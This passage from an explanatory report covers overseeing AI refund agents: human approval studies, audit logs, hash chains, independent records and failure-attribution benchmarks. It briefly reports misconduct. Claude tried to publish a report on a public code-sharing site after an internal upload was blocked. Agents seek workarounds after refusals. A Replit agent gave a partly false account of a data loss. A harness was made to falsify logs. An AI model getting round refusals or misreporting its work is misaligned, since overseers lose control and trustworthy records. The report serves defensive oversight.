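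In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026; not the Yan who wrote for Cognition) found a weaker version of the same problem among people outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action, and another saw only the actions a model had picked out. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

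| | Approve every action | Model picks what to ask about | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model identified all seven unrequested actions, but the second group then approved nearly half of them. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They later approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

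Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is arguably helpful. Without that action, the group's approval rate for unrequested actions falls from 40% to 32%. No real money was at stake, and Ting Yan assigned all the later recruits to the third group, so assignment wasn't fully random. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that an employee will reliably block unrequested actions that the software sends for approval.

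Asking a person to approve more requests can lead them to catch fewer errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, from modelling rather than tests on people, that each extra request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose an employee must approve a shop's refunds over $100. She sees 200 a day, ten of them wrong, and catches six of the errors. If the shop lowers the limit to $50, she might see 400 refunds, 20 of them wrong. If the extra work reduces the share of errors she catches to a quarter, she will catch only five. These numbers are invented, but the shop can measure its own by adding a few requests with known errors to the queue each week and counting how many she catches. It can set the payment code to refuse these test requests even if she approves them.

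The approval screen matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. A refund screen should therefore show the photograph, the policy clause, the amount and any earlier refunds instead of the raw tool call.

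It also helps if employees can change a request as well as accept or reject it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has this option, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and it would let an employee settle the claim for a new tank plus $30. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks to reduce fatigue and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving requests, so an employee whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly would be a poor choice.

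### When nobody answers, or the answer is no

If an order lookup times out, the agent can try again, but repeating a refund risks paying the customer twice. The usual solution is to give each refund a unique reference and have the payment service ignore a second request with the same one. Retries also need a limit. Sala and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps retrying after an error can use up its budget in minutes.

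Approvals can also time out. Aegis pauses the agent completely while it waits for a person, checks for a decision every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes. That works for a developer at a keyboard but not for a claim that arrives at eleven at night. The shop could instead save the request, end the run and start a new one when an employee decides. Code would then have to check the order again, in case someone had already paid the refund by hand.

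The checking software can break down too. A system that "fails closed" blocks actions until the check is working again, while one that "fails open" lets them through. Payments should fail closed, although this means a server that breaks on a Saturday could hold up every refund until Monday. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions, includes a plan to test how the system handles such failures by deliberately interrupting the service. It also proposes measuring how long people take to confirm a request and how often they abandon one, but no results have been published.

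Agents that are refused an action tend to look for another way to finish the task, which *Let the Agent Do It?* describes as part of their design. This is often useful, but when Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked that too. A refund agent that can't pay $200 might offer $200 in store credit, which is another reason to apply one limit to everything the shop gives away.

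The shop can reduce the problem by having the control point return a reason and a permitted next step, such as passing the claim to an employee. The shop should also stop the agent after repeated refusals. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session.

### What companies were doing in 2025 and 2026

Most companies that use agents seem to have accepted these drawbacks. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 other systems between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams used fixed workflows, often with an agent handling the individual tasks. Only one let its agent explore without such constraints, in a sandbox with strict automatic tests. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. The researchers conclude that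 teams deliberately give up some capability to gain control.

Human checking was the most common way to evaluate the agent's output in the same survey, used by 74% of respondents, while 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used rules. Respondents could pick several methods, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it reports that 74% of teams depend mainly on people. Only 31 people answered this question, compared with 60 for the one about steps.

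The sample has other limits. The researchers began with teams they knew and found others from there. They advertised the survey partly at events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, where many of them work. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the 20 cases include six pilots. The researchers caution readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study also covers only agents that reached deployment. It can't show that fixed workflows succeed more often, since teams whose projects failed may have used them just as often.

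Newer studies mostly agree. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) rates 12 companies on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Each company's most autonomous system in production was at level 1 in seven cases, level 2 in four and level 3 in one. At level 2, agents did limited jobs such as code review, and people or tests checked the results. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, in which people verified 69% of agents' decisions at large companies.

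Coding agents, by contrast, are moving away from asking a person to approve each action. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual users of Claude Code and for small teams. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Under this default, a separate model, rather than a person, is the first to review each action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

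### Whether better models will make the structure obsolete

Supporters of the single-agent design argue that hand-built structure becomes a hindrance as models improve. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019) argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing power eventually outperformed methods with built-in human knowledge by a large margin. Building in knowledge could help in the short term, but the general methods improved as computing got cheaper. On this view, the shop's fixed steps are built-in human knowledge. They help a model that can't plan a refund by itself, but they will hold back a later model that could work out how to give the customer her new tank and $30.

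This is a strong argument against structure that makes up for something a model can't do. Titanium's developers, for example, removed their long formatting instructions once the framework could enforce a schema. Splitting a ledger among several agents because a single agent loses track is another example. The shop should expect to remove such structure as models improve.

The $100 limit, by contrast, sets how much the shop allows the agent to spend without asking. A highly skilled agent can still have such a limit, just as excellent employees do. Nian and colleagues point out that the authority a user has granted doesn't appear in the text the model reads, so even a more intelligent model can't work it out. Sutton's argument about how to make AI more capable doesn't cover who may approve a payment.

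Some structure does both jobs. With a fixed sequence, the model doesn't have to plan and can't skip the approval step. The shop can separate the two jobs by asking whether it would still want a step if the model never made a mistake. It would probably let such a model investigate complaints in any order, but might still want an employee to approve a $5,000 refund.

Upgrading to a newer model can also break a workflow. This happened to some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, because their prompts and tests had come to depend on how the old model behaved. They ended up running both models. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers of coding agents between February and May 2026 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* and found that a provider's update could similarly change how an agent planned and used its tools.

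This shows that companies can't count on a better model to improve their system automatically. But it also supports the case for a single agent, because a more elaborate structure has more places where a new model can break something. The spending limit in the payment code is among the parts least likely to break. When a new model arrives, the shop can keep that limit, remove the other steps one at a time, and test whether each still helps.

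The shop may eventually want to raise the limit as well, and its own records are a better basis for that than a model's benchmark scores. If 3,000 refunds between $100 and $150 have gone through without a recorded error, the error rate for similar refunds is probably below one in a thousand. That estimate holds only if someone would have noticed the errors, and employees may have approved the refunds without reading them. Someone else should therefore recheck a random sample before the shop changes the limit.

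## Keeping a record that can settle what happened

An employee who checks a refund can stop a mistake before the shop sends the money. If somebody disputes the refund two months later, her check helps the shop only if the shop recorded it. The shop already keeps a trace of every run, but a trace that is good enough for debugging may not contain what an auditor needs.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scores agents by reading their traces. Each trace holds the user's request, the prompt the model received, its plan, every tool call with its inputs and result, and the final answer. A developer could quickly find a wrong tool call in it. But the listed fields don't include approvals, the version of the company's rules or any protection against editing, so the trace couldn't establish that the shop was allowed to pay. Developers may also keep traces for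 only a sample of runs. They can soon find a fault that affects one refund in ten from a sample, but it won't help them settle a dispute over a refund it leaves out.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues propose two metrics for each of their five conditions for audit evidence. These are the simplest:

| Condition | Auditor's question | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | Share of the relevant actions that appear in the record |
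| Coverage of the whole run | What led up to it? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that appear in the record |
| Checkable rules | Did it follow the rules? | Share of the rules that the record can settle either way |
| Attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain from the part that acted back to the person who asked |
| Protection against alteration | Can anyone trust the record? | A level from 0 (none) to 3 (signed) |

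The first condition needs its second metric, record fidelity, because a log can list every action and still omit details needed to settle what happened. Suppose an auditor needs the amount, card, claim number, policy clause and time of each refund. If the log shows only that the agent called the refund tool at 14:02, it contains one of those five details, so its fidelity is 20% even though no action is missing.

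The record needs to cover the whole run because the same payment can look routine or suspicious depending on what came before it. Suppose the agent first requested the refund under the clause on late deliveries, the control point refused, and the agent tried again under the clause on damage. The second request may be an attempt to correct a mistake or to get around the refusal. An auditor who sees only the second request won't know to question it.

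Each organisation has to set its own minimum scores, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how high they should be. An organisation can also have a good average score and still be unable to settle a particular dispute. If the shop has five refund rules and can use its log to check four of them, it scores 80% on checkable rules, but the dispute may be about the fifth.

### A refund with no recorded approval

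The shop's rule is that an employee must approve any refund over $100 before payment. Suppose this is the log for the coffee machine:

| Entry | Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Agent | Opens claim 5172: cracked water tank, day 34 |
| 2 | 14:02:12 | Order lookup | Returns the order: $200 paid after voucher, no earlier refund |
| 3 | 14:02:15 | Policy search | Returns clause 12 (damage in transit), policy version 9 |
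| 4 | 14:02:31 | Agent | Requests $200 to the original card under clause 12 |
| 5 | 14:02:31 | Control point | Holds the request because it is over $100 |
| 6 | 15:17:40 | Control point | Releases the request |
| 7 | 15:17:41 | Payment service | Pays $200 to the original card |

An auditor can see from this log that the shop paid the right sum to the right card and cited a clause on damage, but not whether anyone approved the payment. Entry 6 may mean that an employee pressed "approve", that an engineer cleared a stuck queue, or that the control point let the request through after a timeout. All three histories would leave the same seven entries.

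Even if the shop also logged every prompt, every token count and the courier's whole tracking page, the three histories would still look identical. Nian and colleagues state a general result: if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the record can't show whether the rule was followed, however many events it contains. They call this "not a deep result", since it follows from how they define a rule that a record can settle. It is also slightly too strict. If a rule requires both an approval and payment to the original card, a record of a payment to a stranger's card shows that the rule was broken, even if the record has no information about approval.

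The shop can close the gap by adding one field to entry 6, "approval: A-2093". The number points to an entry in the approval software's own log, which records that employee 214 signed in and approved $200 to the original card for claim 5172 at 15:17:38. That answers the auditor's question. If the field had been "none, released after timeout", it would also have answered her question, by showing that nobody approved the payment.

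The approval has to come from the approval software and cover the exact amount and card. If the agent filled in the field, it might write "approved" because the customer claimed that a manager had agreed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent emails a document outside the firm after someone clicks a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The firm's rule requires a permission from a separate server, which has none on file, so the email breaks the rule despite the click. Even a proper approval shows only that somebody used the employee's account to approve the refund, not that she looked at the photograph.

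Zhao also distinguishes a missing approval from a missing record. If the approval log for that afternoon is complete and contains nothing for claim 5172, the shop broke its own rule. If the shop lost that afternoon's log while moving to new storage, nobody can tell whether the claim was approved. An auditor would then be wrong to report a breach, but she should report the lost log as a failing in its own right.

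### How a log can reveal tampering

At level 1 on the scale that Nian and colleagues use, a log is append-only, which means the software accepts new entries but won't delete or reorder old ones. Someone with direct access to the storage might still change an entry without leaving a sign. A hash chain, at level 2, makes such a change visible:

1. For each entry, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the entry.
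2. It copies the hash of each entry into the next one.
3. If someone later changes "$200" to "$90" in entry 4, the hash of entry 4 no longer matches the copy in entry 5. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 5, which then fails to match the copy in entry 6, and so on to the end. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log of this type in which a check reports the first broken link.
4. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute every hash after the change. The shop can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, which keeps it for comparison.

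At level 3, the software also signs entries with a secret key, so anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people must still trust an organisation that runs its own append-only log. Signing a log late doesn't show that its earlier entries are intact, because someone may have changed the log before the first signature.

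None of these methods can prove that an event missing from the log didn't happen. If the agent's software never writes an entry for a refund, the chain still links the remaining entries and every signature is valid. A log with half the refunds missing can therefore reach the highest level on the scale. Zhao, who also worked on the earlier paper, now treats completeness as a separate requirement.

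Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the log written by the agent's harness, the program that calls the tools and records the run. They then made the harness falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

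Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records were missing replies, either for this reason or for one other. The same fault in the refund system could hide an earlier request for $400.

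### A record that the agent's software doesn't write

To calculate what share of the agent's actions its log contains, the shop needs a count of those actions from a source other than the log. For refunds, it can use the payment company's own list. Comparing that list with the log shows which refunds are missing from the log and which logged refunds the company never made, which are errors or fabrications.

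Dai and colleagues built such a second record for their coding agents. Separate software logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and every process the harness started. In one test, using comparison rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Reading the logs carefully was much less effective. In another set of records, the best of three AI models flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones. People, deciding by a majority of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

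The tests covered only five harnesses and 14 tasks of up to seven minutes each. The comparison also works only if nobody has tampered with the second record. The researchers checked this by asking the model's provider for its copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. A shop would need a similar arrangement with its payment company.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt for it, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. This would give the shop a second record automatically, but only if the payment company agreed to issue receipts.

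The second record matters most when the auditor asks about all refunds instead of one. A single unapproved refund disproves the claim "an employee approved every refund over $100". To support the claim, the auditor needs an independent list of every such refund, with a matching approval for each. Zhao proves that signatures on the shop's own entries can't replace that list, because omitting a refund doesn't change the signatures on the other entries.

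### The agent's own account

Suppose the trace also contains the model's explanation, "I confirmed that an employee had approved this refund." That explanation comes from the same model that may have made the mistake, and the model can produce it without having checked anything. The Replit agent gave Lemkin a partly false account, telling him that his data could not be restored. Asking the refund agent two months later is no better, because it has no memory of the run beyond what the shop saved. It would read the log and generate a plausible explanation, perhaps a different one each time.

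Readers tend to give such explanations too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to explain what happened in a run and to label the evidence they cited. The share of evidence that the models labelled as supported by something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share found by a mechanical check. When the harness had inserted a false sentence, one of the models quoted it as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

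A record of an agent's actions can reveal an error that the agent repeats in its own account. In another experiment, the researchers changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before the agent's model saw it. The false result appeared in the agent's log and in the second record's copy of what the model had read. But the second record also included each process's exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter. For a refund, the payment company's record of the transfer would serve the same purpose.

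These experiments tested whether an agent's statements are good evidence of what happened. They don't show whether the reasoning a model writes down is how it reached its decision. A developer can still use that reasoning to decide where to look first. For example, if the agent wrote that clause 12 allows 30 days when the clause allows 60, that error is a good place to start.

### One continuous trace or several boundaries

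Nobody seems to have measured the two designs against the five conditions, but the definitions suggest where each should do well:

| Condition | One agent | Separate components |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | One trace can hold every tool call in order | Each boundary has defined fields, so code can reject an incomplete entry |
| Coverage of the whole run | Retries appear in sequence, but an approval given elsewhere may be missing | Each part can record its own retries and approvals, but someone has to join the logs |
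| Checkable rules | The reason for a decision may exist only in free text | A field such as "eligible: yes, clause 12" is easy for code to check |
| Attribution | The chain is short, but every decision belongs to "the agent" | The chain can identify the part that erred, if no link is missing |
| Protection against alteration | One program usually writes the whole trace | Different parts can keep separate logs, if the shop sets them up that way |

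A case is easier to follow from start to finish with the single agent, because the customer's first message and the final payment are in the same trace. But anything in the agent's context could have influenced the refund, and Nian and colleagues note that a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on. A separate eligibility check receives only the complaint, the order and the policy clauses, so the shop can save exactly what the model was given.

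Components lose this advantage if they drop the link to the original request. Suppose one agent handles the complaint and passes "refund $200" to a payment agent without the claim number. The log then shows which agent paid, but not who asked for the payment or why. Even the Aegis control point records which component made each call but not the full chain that led to it. The shop can avoid much of the problem by giving every claim a number and making each component reject requests without one.

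A single refund agent can offer most of the benefits of a component-based system if separate software handles approvals and payments and keeps its own logs. Several agents that write to one log through the same harness still produce a record with only one source.

### When part of the record is missing

If the approval field is missing, the shop can look for the information elsewhere. The approval software may have a login record, and the employee may have emailed the customer. But if nothing recorded the approval, no later analysis can recover it.

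Nian and colleagues report some success with the narrower problem of identifying which agent wrote each part of a text after the log has gone. Their method slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words as it writes, leaving a statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, the method scored only 22% to 24% on a different measure of identifying agents, while other methods scored at most 4%. They don't define that measure, so the practical value of this result is hard to judge.

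The method has to be in place before an agent writes the text, and it can't show whether anyone approved a payment. If a shop has only one refund agent, the method would add almost nothing, because the shop already knows which agent wrote the text.

### How strong the evidence is

Nian and colleagues claim that most agent systems are hard to audit, citing a scan of six open-source projects that found 617 possible security flaws. They treat this as a lower limit on the problem, because a system that accepts unchecked input is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. The connection is plausible, but the number of security flaws in a project doesn't show whether it keeps a complete log, and even a secure project might have no log.

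The number of real flaws is also uncertain. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence category. When the researchers ran a later version on another project, OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 as probable false alarms. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its plug-ins, so the same false alarm rate may not apply to the six projects, but the result is still a good reason not to treat 617 as a count of confirmed flaws.

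The researchers used their own tools throughout, haven't fully audited a working system, and examined no commercial products. Zhao's later paper doesn't make up for this, because its examples are invented and nobody has tested its method.

Dai and colleagues, a separate group, provide more direct evidence on one of the five conditions. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, and the other 13 did not. An AI model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. People checked a sample of the wider review, but not this question.

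### Storage, privacy and confidentiality

A second record takes up about as much space as the first. In tests by Dai and colleagues, it needed 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked, although their own version used 2.78 times because it saved repeated copies. A log that saves an agent's full context at every step can take far more space, because it stores the same history each time. Saving each new piece of text once would be enough.

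Privacy is harder to deal with. A complete refund record may contain the customer's address, her photographs and a remark about her health. It may also reveal the shop's fraud checks to anyone who steals it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with privacy laws that limit how much data a company keeps, but don't work out a solution. Some laws also require companies to keep certain logs, so the shop can't delete everything early.

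The shop can reduce the conflict by storing the short facts needed to check its rules separately from the messages and photographs. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content and can later erase it without breaking the hash chain, which works if the chain depends on a hash of the content instead of the content itself. The shop can then no longer read the customer's message, but if she produces a copy, it can check that the copy matches. Someone could still discover a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matched. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value before hashing and keeping that value secret.

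### Shared formats for traces

A shop that buys its refund agent from one company and its approval software from another needs records that can be combined. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names and formats for software traces, including traces of AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's name and version, the model, the number of tokens and the type of any error. It makes recording prompts and replies optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. None of its fields for creating or calling an agent records an approval, so software can follow the format exactly and still produce the log with the gap in entry 6.

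The format is also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for a stable version. It also lists changes between versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider.

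Other organisations are drafting standards for the audit record itself. By September 2026, an international standard for AI logging had reached its final draft. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires audit records to reveal tampering and contain at least seven specified fields. According to Zhao, these fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A refund record could therefore meet the minimum without showing the amount or the card.

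For now, the shop has to add its own fields for the approval, the amount, the card and the policy version. It should also store the version of the trace format with each entry, so that someone reading the record in three years can look up what the field names meant.

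## Finding the cause of a failure

A complete record can show that an employee approved a $200 refund and that the money went to the right card. But it may not explain why the shop refunded a customer who had asked for a $25 spare part. To fix the system, a developer needs to identify the component and step that caused the failed run, which is called failure attribution.

### The decisive error

A failed run often contains several mistakes, some of them harmless. An agent may look up the wrong order, notice and look up the right one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a test for finding the mistake that matters. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with one mistake corrected. The mistake is decisive if

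Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

The researchers define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction turns a failed run into a success.

Which step is identified as the cause of a failure can depend on what happens after that step is corrected. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Suppose an agent makes a harmless mistake at step 2 and a fatal one at step 9. Read literally, their rule also corrects step 9 when testing step 2, so the harmless mistake is identified as the cause. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead define the test as correcting one step and letting the system continue from there. This is closer to what a developer can do, but the system might avoid the mistake at step 9 by luck.

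### Tracing one wrong refund

Suppose a customer's coffee machine arrives with a cracked water tank. She asks for a refund, but only if the shop has no spare tank. The shop has plenty, but its component-based system refunds $200 and sends no tank.

The system begins with a model that summarises the customer's emails in a form with three fields, for the order, the fault and the remedy. These are the values the developer finds at each boundary:

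| Part | What it received | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The customer's email | Order number; cracked tank; refund |
| Eligibility | The form and the policy | Yes, under clause 12 |
| Amount | The order record | $200 |
| Approval | The form, photograph, clause and amount | Approved by an employee |
| Payment | The approved amount | $200 to the original card |

Each part acted correctly on what it received. Even the summary model filled in the form it was given, which had no field for a condition. The developer can confirm that this handoff caused the failure in five steps:

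1. **Reproduce the failure.** She restores the versions of the model, prompts and policy that were in use, connects a test payment service and runs the email 20 times. The system pays in 17 runs. In the other three, the summary squeezes the condition into the "fault" field, and the eligibility check returns "unclear".

2. **Inspect each boundary.** She compares what each part received with what it passed on. The condition is in the email but missing from the form.

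3. **Replace one output.** She adds the condition to the form by hand and leaves everything else alone.

4. **Rerun many times.** With the original form held fixed, the system pays in all 20 runs. With the corrected form, it pays in one and sends the other 19 to an employee, who can order the tank.

5. **Fix the cause and retest the whole system.** She adds a "conditions" field and has code send any claim that uses it to an employee. She then reruns the full set of test claims, because the model might start entering harmless remarks in the new field and flood the staff with claims.

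The second step matters because a successful replacement doesn't prove that the original output was wrong. Changing the eligibility answer from "yes" to "unclear" would also stop the refund, even though "yes" was the right answer to the form. The summary is the decisive step, but a better summary model might not help, because it would have the same three fields to fill in.

The reruns reduce the chance that a failed repair appears to work by luck. Suppose a different fault recurs in only 60% of reruns. One clean run after a repair is weak evidence that it worked, since the old system would run cleanly 40% of the time. If the repair had no effect, five clean runs in a row would happen only about 1% of the time.

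Repeating a run exactly is possible but difficult. Du and Chen (2026) did it in *Audita* with fixed model weights and random seeds, running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. Sharing the server with other requests can change the order of the arithmetic, which can change the output. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't control these conditions, so it has to compare failure rates over many reruns and check how closely each rerun follows the original.

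### Which design is easier to debug

The single-agent design would have avoided this fault, because the customer's email would have stayed in the context until the payment. If the agent had paid anyway, the developer would have had one trace to read, with the condition in the context and a refund request further down. But the only intermediate step she could have checked was the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached the decision.

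She could still remove or change one piece of the context at a time and rerun the agent. With 40 emails, tool results and policy clauses in the context, 20 reruns for each would take 800 runs, and she would miss any failure that depended on two pieces together. A repair is also harder to contain, because a new sentence in the prompt about conditional requests may change how the agent handles late deliveries, so she has to retest everything it does.

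Long traces are hard for people to diagnose too. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes 486 failed runs in which three people each marked the critical error. On customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps, their agreement score was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It fell to 0.67 on programming tasks averaging 120 steps. The longer runs were also full of code, which may also have lowered agreement. In both sets, most failures arose in the agent's reasoning. The paper interprets this as a sign that agents mainly misread what had built up in their context.

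With separate components, the developer can test the eligibility check on a hundred saved forms, or replace it, without changing the payment code, but those tests would have missed the lost condition.

Faults between parts are common in multi-agent systems. Cemri and colleagues (2025) compiled a widely used taxonomy of the ways these systems fail, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises as failures of design, coordination and verification. According to Du and Chen, the taxonomy showed that many failures come from coordination between agents rather than from any one model. It is still useful as a checklist, but the systems it covered are now old, and a developer can't use a list of failure types alone to find which one caused a particular error, such as a wrong refund.

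In either design, the cause of a failure may lie outside the run. *TRACE* (2026) includes a planted fault in a payment system. The agent follows an instruction file that applies the ordinary process to invoices under $50,000, but the current policy sets the limit at $25,000, so a $45,000 invoice skips the procurement department. The agent later ignores two fields showing that procurement still has to review the invoice, so someone looking for bad steps might blame the agent instead of correcting the file.

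Neither design is easier to debug in general. Components make a fault easier to isolate only if someone saved the data passed between them, and a single agent's trace is easier to follow only if the run is short. Using separate code for the amount and the payment in a single refund agent also makes debugging easier, because the developer can quickly rule out those two steps.

### Automated diagnosis in 2025 and 2026

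Finding the cause of a failure by hand is slow. For the Who&When benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then had language models search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. On the hand-built system, whose logs were longer, no method found the right step more than about 9% of the time.

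Those figures are now a historical baseline. The best published results on the same benchmark appear to be those of Deng and colleagues, from October 2026. Their method, DeFA, works in four stages:

1. It links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. A model has to infer these links from the trace.
2. It lists the steps that may have broken a requirement of the task.
3. It traces where each suspected error came from and whether later steps repeated or corrected it.
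4. A model compares the suspects and chooses the one whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent fetched a table that listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. Another agent left the film out when it compared the rankings at step 16, which led to a wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

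The newer results below all use the same model, GLM-5.2:

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% | – |
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

The comparison with 2025 is rough, because Zhang and colleagues averaged results from tests with and without the right answer to the task. Even so, newer models alone don't account for the improvement. The three models that Deng and colleagues tested still found only 15% to 18% of the steps when they read the whole log at once. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better when simply asked what caused the failure.

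DeFA still misses the exact step nearly half the time. Its lead matters less if a developer also reads the three steps on either side of the suggested one. In that case, asking a model about the whole log works almost as well, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it worked slightly better than DeFA. The exact step matters more if software uses the answer to make repairs automatically, but even imperfect diagnoses can be useful there. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a program that writes instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's normal version.

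### Planted errors and real ones

Some methods have scored higher on other benchmarks. On Who&When Pro, DeFA found the exact step in 80% of a sample of text runs, and ReCast, the method of Jin and colleagues, found it in 91%. *CatchBench* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as 12,326 runs in which researchers planted an error. Planting errors makes labelling easy, because the researchers already know where each one is.

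A method can also find planted errors without understanding the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 Who&When Pro runs from an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error because of how the benchmark's designers had restarted the run, so a rule that always blamed the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time without reading any of it. In a second agent system, which supplies about half the benchmark's text runs, a simple word-based classifier found 95% of the errors by scoring each step's reasoning separately.

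Xu and Gao then trained models on the labels from the text-game runs. These models scored almost 100%, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1 without such training. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about four. A company that bought one of these trained models because of its high score could find that it fails on the company's own logs.

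The difference also appears on a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures. The word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% overall, but the classifier found 66% of the planted errors and only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The planted and natural failures cover different kinds of task, so planting may not explain the whole gap.

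ReCast may have relied on such clues, though none of this proves it. It learned from other runs in Who&When Pro before scoring 91% there, but it scored only 45% and 33% on the two parts of the original Who&When. The lower figures are a better guide to real failures. However, *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that the original benchmark's 184 runs offer little variety of agents and tasks.

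Another benchmark, TraceElephant, provides more of the information a developer would have. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), it includes the context each agent received at every step as well as what the agent wrote. In the refund case, this context would show that the eligibility check never received the customer's condition. ReCast scored only 36% and 27% on two parts of TraceElephant, so such failures remain hard to diagnose.

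### Several causes, or none in the log

A failure may have no single decisive error. Suppose the shop lets either of two agents release a held refund. Both wrongly release the same $200, and the payment code ignores the duplicate. If the developer corrects only one agent, the other still releases the money, so neither mistake passes the test for a decisive error.

In other cases, correcting either of two mistakes would have prevented the failure. Suppose an agent requests $240 instead of $200, and the checking code fails to compare the request with the order. The rule attributes the overpayment only to the agent because the agent acted first.

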